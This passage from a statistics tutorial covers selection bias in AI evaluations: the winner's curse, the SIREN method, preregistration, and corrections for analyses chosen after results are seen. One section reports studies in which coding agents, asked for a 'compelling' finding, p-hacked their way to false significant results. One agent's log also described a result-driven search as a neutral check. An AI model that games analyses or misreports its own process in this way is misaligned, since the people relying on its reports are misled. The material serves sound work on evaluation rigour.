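where $e_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. With 20 candidates it falls to 3.3 points at a correlation of 0.5 and to 1.5 points at 0.9. It also shrinks if one candidate is much better than the rest, because that candidate wins whatever the noise.

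In the running example, suppose an evaluator tries 20 wordings that all leave the harmful rate at 25%. With a correlation of 0.5, the best wording would appear to lower the rate by about 2.9 percentage points. Pairing the prompts doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator has still picked the luckiest of 20 sets of answers.

Sample splitting avoids this bias, but one random split can give a noticeably different answer from the next.

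### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that averages over many splits. It starts after the search for prompts has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of candidate prompts. From here on, nobody may add or rewrite a candidate.
2. Take a pool of test items that the search never used, and score every candidate on every item.
3. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
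4. Turn each candidate's average on the scoring half into a weight, with higher weights for higher scores.
5. Compute the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the held-out half.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for ten splits and average the results.
7. Estimate how much each item influenced the final figure, both through the held-out scores and through the weights. Multiply these influences by random numbers, 2,000 times over, to get a confidence interval.

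In symbols, with $S_{rk}$ and $T_{rk}$ for candidate $k$'s average on the scoring and held-out halves of split $r$, the estimate from $R$ splits is

$$\hat\theta = \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{k} q_{rk}\,T_{rk}, \qquad q_{rk} = \frac{e^{S_{rk}/\tau}}{\sum_{l} e^{S_{rl}/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the leader. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the rule becomes picking a single winner. SIREN uses smooth weights because its interval relies on the weights changing only slightly when the scores change slightly. Picking a single winner breaks this condition when two candidates are nearly tied. In a simulation of such near-ties, nominal 95% intervals contained their target as little as 89.8% of the time with a single winner, and 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights.

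The clearest evidence for SIREN comes from simulations with 500 items in which all candidates are equally good. With one candidate, the ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value 95.7% of the time. With 50 candidates, the winner's score was 4.3 points too high and the ordinary interval contained the true value only 49.3% of the time. Every interval that missed the true value was too high. SIREN's interval contained the true value 94.4% of the time with the same number of candidates. Zhang and colleagues also compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidate prompts and the other with 3. The system with 50 had the higher best score 94% of the time.

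The results on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used two search procedures and four search budgets, which gives 176 combinations, each with 6 or 10 shortlisted prompts and over 1,100 test items. The first column of figures below shows each method's results against SIREN's target, the expected score of SIREN's weighted rule. The second shows them against the target of the method's own rule.

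| Reported score | Average error against SIREN's target | Average error against its own target |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score on all items | 1.85 points | 0.22 points |
| Winner on one half, scored on the other | 1.67 | 1.28 |
| The same, averaged over ten splits | 1.30 | 0.56 |
| SIREN | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Most of the gap in the first column comes from the choice of target, not from inflation in the winner's score. These experiments set $\tau = 1$ and score prompts from 0 to 1, so a prompt that scores 5 points higher than another gets only 5% more weight. SIREN's target is then close to a plain average over the shortlist, including its bad prompts. In one case (Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, with random search and the smallest budget), the best shortlisted prompt scored 32.4%, the original prompt scored 32.5%, and SIREN's target was 21.3%. Luck can't explain an 11-point gap when the standard error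 is about 1.3 points. The 21.3% is of little use to a developer who plans to deploy the best prompt.

The second column probably understates the winner's curse. Zhang and colleagues compute that column by resampling the observed table of scores and treating its averages as the truth, including any luck that helped the winner. If ten equally good prompts were scored independently on this many items, the excess would be about 2 points. Shared items and real differences between prompts would reduce it. The actual excess was probably between 0.2 and 2 points.

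SIREN's guarantee holds for large samples and is conditional on the finished search and its frozen shortlist. It covers the weighted rule, but not the single prompt that a search returns or what would happen if the developer ran the search again. Zhang and colleagues reran one search on five fresh development samples to see how much these limits matter. The difference between the weighted rule from one search and the winners from repeated searches had a 95% interval of −3.0 to 1.9 points, which is too wide to show that the two agree within a point.

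An evaluator who has already chosen one system prompt can answer the question more directly with a single test on unused test prompts. SIREN is better for comparing whole tuning procedures, particularly when one team has searched much harder than another.

### Other ways to correct for the choice

*Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) gives a method for shortlisting configurations by any rule and then estimating the full distribution of each one's results from the same data. This is useful for measures such as response time or severity, where the worst cases matter more than the average. The method widens the confidence bands so that, on average, at most a chosen share of the shortlisted configurations have bands that miss the true distribution.

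Reusing all the data is more likely to beat sample splitting when the shortlist is less selective. With a 5% error allowance, their formula implies that choosing one configuration out of 20 gives narrower bands than splitting only if the split would leave less than 37% of the data for the test. An even split leaves 50%, so it gives narrower bands in that case. If the analyst keeps 10 of the 20, the threshold rises to 51%, and reusing all the data is slightly better than an even split.

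The winner's curse can also make a new method look worse than it is, if the evaluator compares it with a baseline chosen for its high score. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) study how much a system could gain over the best single model by sending each question to whichever of eight models answers it correctly. Picking the best model on the same questions inflates its score, so the estimated gain is too small on average. The ordinary confidence interval is still unreliable. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, the estimated gain was 9.7 points, with an ordinary 95% interval of 6.6 to 13.6. An interval that accounts for the choice among eight models ran from 1.6 to 18.1, though it is conservative by design.

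### When reusing a test set does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have chosen models by their scores on the same public test sets for years, sometimes with surprisingly little damage. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) provides the best-known evidence. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models kept nearly the same ranking, and those that had gained most on the old test usually gained at least as much on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost most of their advantage. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

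In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom and colleagues traced much of the ImageNet drop to regression to the mean. Recht and colleagues had matched the new images to the old ones by how often human annotators agreed with an image's label, which they estimated from a few annotators per image. Some images passed because their annotators happened to agree with the label, so the new set was harder than its measured agreement suggested. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting for this noise reduces the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to 3.6.

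Language models pose a further problem because test questions can end up in their training data. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some model families scored several points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models showed little or no drop.

The ImageNet result gives limited reassurance about safety evaluations, mainly because their test sets are much smaller. ImageNet's standard test has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is 0.2 points, and the best of 1,000 equally good models would look at most about 0.6 points too good. With 400 prompts, the best of only 20 can look 4.7 points too good. With the 30 prompts in OpenAI's extremist propaganda category, the best of 20 would look about 17 points too good if the true score were 50%.

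## Analysis plans, AI analysts and checks on a published report

Evaluators often have neither the complete list of possible analyses that Bonferroni needs nor the exact selection rule that conditional inference needs. An evaluator who reads transcripts, rewords the judge's instructions and drops a few broken prompts makes choices that nobody records, and an AI agent may try hundreds of regressions before it reports one. The most reliable remedy is to write down the analysis before any results exist. If results already exist, the evaluator can sometimes measure how much the choice of analysis depended on them.

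### What an analysis plan has to fix

Economists call such a document a pre-analysis plan, and preregistration means publicly filing a dated copy before collecting data. The practice began in clinical trials. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents need it too, because researchers can easily try another variant and few norms require them to report the ones they tried. The choices Vaccaro lists include the model, the prompt wording, the settings and whether to redesign an experiment after seeing the results.

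For the running example, the plan would need at least these entries:

| Item | Entry in the plan | What the evaluator could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of harmful answers over all 400 prompts | Switch to severity or toxicity if that shows a larger drop |
| Intervention | One system prompt, quoted in full | Report the best of several wordings |
| Prompts | A fixed file, with a note of how each prompt got into it | Leave out categories where the system prompt fails |
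| Exclusions | None; an empty answer counts as harmless | Drop awkward answers from one arm |
| Covariates | None, because both arms use the same prompts | Add interactions until the main coefficient looks good |
| Grader | The judge model's version, its full instructions and the cutoff for "harmful" | Reword the criteria |
| Stopping rule | One answer per prompt in each arm, then one test | Add prompts until the result is significant |

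Rules for excluding data can decide a result. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark of harmful omissions in medical answers, tested whether each model's median score for omission harm exceeds 0.5. The plan was to exclude empty answers and average the scores within each scenario, but the paper instead scored answers individually and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a 4. Its table of deviations also reports the outcome under the registered rule, where the hypothesis held for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Counting an empty answer as an omission may well be the more sensible rule, but readers can see how much the result depends on it only because there was a plan.

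The grader needs the same care, because most criteria in AI evaluations are written in ordinary language and are easy to reword after the results are in, as *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) points out. The researchers put their predictions, pass criteria, full prompts and grading scripts in one file before generating any data. They also stored the file's hash, a short code that changes if any character in the file changes, and an automatic check recomputes it after every change to the project. Their software stops if the provider returns a different model from the one in the plan.

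Without a stopping rule, repeated testing can raise the false positive rate. If an evaluator tests the results after 100, 200, 300 and 400 prompts, and stops as soon as p is below 0.05, a system prompt with no effect will pass 12.6% of the time. Requiring p < 0.018 at each of the four tests keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

A plan also has to predate the results, which outsiders can hardly verify when anyone can query a released model in seconds. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a plan for models that didn't exist yet. After trying 11 configurations on 14 existing models, the researchers registered the datasets, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026, then applied the plan to six models that came out later. Only the first of these, Grok 4.20, counted as the confirmatory test.

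An evaluator who has to judge a current model can't wait for the next one, but can hold back some of the data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, used development data to fix 13 predictions, including numerical limits, and then scored the test data only once. Nine predictions were correct as written. Some of the other four may have failed because the limits were narrow rather than because the claims were wrong, but without the plan the researchers could easily have adjusted the limits and reported 13 successes.

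### Results added after the plan

Analysis plans rarely cover everything. The plan for a health-insurance experiment in Oregon ran to 159 pages for a 50-page paper, and the researchers later registered ten more plans for follow-up papers. Some teams downgrade all their claims after any departure from the plan. The preregistration for one of the studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) made every claim "descriptive only" if a single deviation was recorded, and the researchers followed this rule when a deviation occurred.

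Sarfati and Vilfort (2026), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, show that such strictness is often unnecessary. They define the deviation set as the datasets for which the researchers would have reported the extra result. They use conditional inference, comparing the observed data only with datasets in that set.

Suppose the evaluator planned to test the harmful rate and found z = 2.25, counting drops as positive. Because this was significant, the evaluator also reports a severity score, which fell by 2.2 standard errors. The one-sided p-value for severity is 0.014. If the two z-statistics have a correlation of 0.5, the planned result would have stayed significant for any severity z above

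$$2.2-\frac{2.25-1.96}{0.5}=1.62$$

when we hold fixed the part of the planned result that doesn't move with severity. The corrected p-value is therefore

$$\frac{\Pr(z>2.2)}{\Pr(z>1.62)}=\frac{0.0139}{0.0526}=0.26$$

The planned result was barely significant. Luck may have helped it reach significance, and the same luck probably improved the severity score too. If the planned result had been z = 4, the corrected p-value would be 0.014, matching the uncorrected one to three decimals. The correction also disappears as the correlation between the planned and added results approaches zero.

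Some additions to the plan need no correction. The ordinary interval holds if the evaluator would have reported the result regardless of the data, for example because a new statistical method appeared or the plan contained an oversight. It also holds if the idea for the analysis came from independent data, such as a pilot on other prompts. Sarfati and Vilfort's examples include a field experiment disrupted by a lightning strike.

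They apply the method to a study of sleep among poor workers in Chennai. The study's researchers had planned to analyse two night-sleep treatments separately, but pooled them after seeing that neither had a significant effect on an overall index of outcomes. In the pooled analysis, the 95% interval for the effect of naps was 0.031 to 0.182. Correcting for this reason for pooling widens the interval to −0.0001 to 0.184, which just includes zero. The researchers also gave a second reason for pooling, which was that workers who had naps had similar results with and without a night-sleep treatment. Correcting for that reason alone leaves the original interval unchanged, because the data were far from the point at which the researchers would have decided differently.

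The weak point is that researchers describe their own reasons for deviating from the plan. Sarfati and Vilfort prove that no useful method can guarantee correct coverage if researchers may state any deviation set they like. As a partial remedy, they vary the stated rule and check whether the conclusion changes. In the Chennai study, "no significant effect" could mean p above 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, which puts the lower end of the interval at 0.025, −0.0001 or −0.041 respectively. For an AI evaluator, retesting the unplanned result on new prompts is usually simpler.

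### When a coding agent chooses the analysis

Coding agents are language models that can read files, write programs and run them. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists used them regularly. An agent with a dataset and a loosely worded question makes the same kinds of choices as a human analyst, but can try far more options.

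To measure how this affects p-values, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a randomised trial of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, with eight baseline characteristics and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. They told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study", and asked it to explain its choice and discuss the alternatives.

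| Agent | Reports whose main finding had p ≤ 0.05 | Tests the agent said it ran (median) | Applied a correction somewhere | Gave the corrected p-value in the opening | Gave no concrete reason for doubt in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 (98%) | 90 | 58% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 (88%) | 312 | 100% | 25% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 (74%) | 342 | 100% | 7% | 31% |
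| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 (54%) | 378 | 96% | 10% | 35% |

The last four columns cover only the significant reports, and all of those findings were false. Nine outcomes at two times give 18 tests. If the tests were independent, at least one would be significant 60% of the time. To reach 98%, GPT-6-Luna therefore had to search more widely, through subgroups or sets of covariates.

Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their findings somewhere in the report, but none of them returned the corrected p-value as the result. Even a prominent correction would have been unreliable, because each agent corrected for the tests it ran, and it would have run different tests on different data.

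Gunsilius and colleagues gave an AI agent real data that Card and Krueger collected in 1992 from 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" that the agent could justify. The agent, GPT-6.1-Sol, reported p = 0.027, counted 26 tests and used Holm's method to raise the p-value to 0.70. On random subsamples of the same restaurants, its count varied from 6 to 194, and it reported 129 different analyses in all. Correcting for 26 tests therefore made the finding non-significant but did not guarantee the error rate, because the agent might have reported other analyses if the data had been different.

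### Replaying the agent

An agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. This makes it possible to measure how much likelier it is to choose an analysis when that analysis gives a small p-value. Gunsilius and colleagues do so in five steps:

1. Save the agent's chosen analysis as a program, along with its p-value.
2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, without replacement, and run the program on each.
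3. Sort the subsamples into a tail, where the program gives a p-value no larger than the original one, and a body, which contains the rest.
4. Give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent with the original instructions, and record whether it chooses the same analysis.
5. Compare how often it does so in the tail and in the body.

If $p$ is the original p-value, and $a_1$ and $a_0$ are the shares of tail and body replays in which the agent chooses the same analysis, then

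$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{p\,a_1}{p\,a_1+(1-p)\,a_0}$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the program's p-value lands in the tail with probability $p$. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is therefore the probability that the evidence would look at least as strong as it did, given that the agent chose this analysis.

With the restaurant data, GPT-6-Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant, with p = 0.0252. On subsamples of 150 restaurants, it chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 tail replays (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 body replays (7.2%). The corrected p-value is

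$$\frac{0.0252\times 0.126}{0.0252\times 0.126+0.9748\times 0.0719}=0.043$$

The selection multiplier is the ratio of the corrected p-value to the original, here 1.72. An agent that chose the analysis equally often in the tail and the body would have a multiplier of 1, and the correction would leave its p-value unchanged. Because a limited number of replays gives only rough estimates of the two rates, the replay test compares an upper 95% limit for the corrected p-value with 0.05. That limit is 0.052, so the finding is no longer significant.

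The method uses subsamples instead of a bootstrap because a bootstrap repeats some observations, and an agent that inspects the data may react to the duplicates. In early runs, agents spent part of the analysis trying to reconcile the size of a subsample with the sample size in the documentation, so the researchers also began changing the documented figures.

The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level, with GPT-6-Luna as the agent. For the real-data row, the researchers used data from three published studies and either shuffled the treatment or invented a new one, so the true effect was zero. In the last two rows, the simulated trial has a real effect on employment.

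| Data | Agent's own p-value | Replay test | Test fixed in advance | Agent's program on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design | 4.1–5.9% |
| Three real studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design | – |
| Simulated trial, effect of 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% | 67.9% |
| Simulated trial, effect of 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

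The 5.1% is 5 datasets out of 99, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%, still far below 98%. But the replay test lost power, finding the smaller effect only half the time. Part of that loss may come from using only 240 replays per dataset, instead of 640, in the rows with a real effect. With 240 replays, the test was stricter than necessary, rejecting a true null hypothesis only 2.0% of the time.

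### What the replay test assumes

Gunsilius and colleagues' first main assumption, selection stability, is that in large samples the multiplier from the subsamples is at least as large as the one that applies to the full data. This can fail when the agent's choice depends on an effect near the limit of detection. An effect of 2 standard errors in the full data is only about 0.6 standard errors in a 10% subsample, so the agent may stop responding to it. The replays would then miss that part of the selection, however many are run. Effects of this size also cause the problems that Leeb and Pötscher found after model selection.

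The other main assumption, recurrence, is that the agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again. This chance can be tiny under an open-ended instruction, and a narrower question makes recurrence more plausible. In the simulated trial with no effect, the agent repeated its original choice in 10.1% of tail replays but only 0.31% of body replays, so 400 body replays produced about one match. For 19 of the 99 datasets there was no match, in which case the test counts as not rejecting.

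The method also relies on the agent describing its analysis accurately and on nobody revising the instructions after seeing results. An agent's stated reasons for its choices are a poor substitute for replays. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried six outcomes and chose one because it had "the clearest negative estimate", though it had described the search in its log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The replays gave a multiplier of 2.42 and raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030.

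An evaluator also cannot assume that a model behaves the same way in every setting. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most compelling result in 97% of replays, and its multiplier was 1.00. The same model reported a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials.

All of these data come from the social sciences, so applying the results to safety evaluations is an inference. The problem probably carries over, because a dataset with 20 harm categories, 60 prompt features and several outcomes offers an agent at least as many analyses to choose from as the simulated trial did. The replay correction may carry over less well. A 10% subsample of 400 prompts has only 40, about two per category, so an agent would probably not find the pattern that guided its choice on the full set. If the agent also wrote the prompts or the judge's instructions, replaying the analysis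 covers only part of the selection.

Safety evaluators can do better by having the agent save its chosen analysis as a program, then running that program once on new prompts (last column of the table). In the simulated trial, this kept false rejections near 5% and detected the smaller effect 68% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the replay test. It requires a second sample as large as the first.

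### What published reports disclose

Readers can apply these corrections only if a report includes enough information, and many reports lack even a standard error. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviews 22 studies that evaluate AI for hiring. Of 28 sets of results, 21 (75%) contained only point estimates, and only four consistently included a measure of variability.

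Reporting is not much better in medical imaging, where more than half of the papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference, gave no measure of uncertainty, according to *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025). Among the papers that gave one, only 12% of those on classifying images and 1% of those on outlining structures in images used confidence intervals. Both surveys cover related fields, so the rates for safety evaluations and system cards could differ.

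*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for how model reports present evaluations of chemical and biological risks. Developers must give at least a confidence interval or standard error for the main statistics, and they earn full credit on this item only if they also state the number of runs. The standard's example text gives a mean score of 47.3% alongside a best run of 68.8%, which is a good way to keep readers from mistaking the best run for a typical one. But a developer could test 20 system prompts, report only the best one's results and still meet these requirements, because the number of runs behind a score doesn't show how many scores the developer compared.

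### Checking a report line by line

Here is an invented report on the running example:

> Our safety system prompt halves harmful answers. We ran 400 prompts from 20 harm categories through the model, then ran them all again with the system prompt added. Of the 100 prompts that had drawn a harmful answer, only 50 still did (p < 0.001). We tested five wordings of the system prompt on these prompts and report the most effective. A judge model marked each answer as harmful or harmless and rated its severity. The appendix has results for all 400 prompts.

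The appendix shows that the system prompt removed 50 harmful answers and introduced 30. The p-value then depends on how much of the search the reader takes into account:

| Comparison | Change in harmful rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: 100 failures, original answers as the baseline | −50 points | 0.000000000000002 |
| The same 100 prompts, with the baseline rerun | −12 points | 0.06 |
| All 400 prompts, no correction | −5 points | 0.025 |
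| All 400 prompts, corrected for five wordings | −5 points | 0.12 |
| All 400 prompts, corrected for 20 possible analyses | −5 points | 0.49 |

**How did the evaluator assign the intervention?** The same model answered the same prompts in both conditions, so covariates don't matter. A reader should still check whether anything else changed between the two runs, such as the judge or the model's settings. If nothing did, the report passes this check and the p-value doesn't change.

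**Did the evaluator rerun the baseline?** The evaluator did not, so the drop includes regression to the mean. Suppose a rerun of the 100 prompts without the system prompt gives 62 harmful answers. Then 38 of the 100 failures disappear without the intervention. If the system prompt removes 27 of the harmful answers in the rerun and introduces 15 new ones, the drop is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of 6.4.

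**What did the evaluator choose after seeing results?** The authors acknowledge choosing the wording this way. They may also have chosen the set of prompts after seeing results, because they ran all 400 but put the 100 failures in the headline. The same is true of the outcome, since they had two measures and highlighted one, the harmful rate. They may have planned to report that rate all along, but the reader can't tell without a dated plan.

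**How many analyses were possible?** Five wordings, two outcomes and two sets of prompts give 20 possible analyses, some of which the authors may never have run. This is a minimum because they could also have singled out a harm category.

If the list of 20 comparisons is complete, a Bonferroni correction works and raises the p-value from 0.025 to 0.49. If the authors produce an analysis plan that names the harmful rate on all 400 prompts as the main result, the correction only has to cover the five wordings, and the p-value is 0.12. It is about 0.10 with a permutation test that shuffles the six answers to each prompt, which also accounts for the baseline answers that all five wordings share. No version of the result is significant at the 0.05 level once the correction includes the choice of wording.

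If the authors can't say how many wordings they tried, or if they asked a coding agent to find the best result in the data, there is no limit to how many analyses could have been tried, and none of these figures is reliable. The reader should then ask for one new test on prompts that nobody has used, with the wording and the analysis program fixed in advance.

The new test should be larger than the first. The best of five equally good wordings would, on average, look about 1.8 points better than it is, so assuming a true drop of 3 points is more cautious than assuming 5. Detecting a 3-point drop with 80% power takes about 1,700 prompts, compared with about 620 for a 5-point drop.
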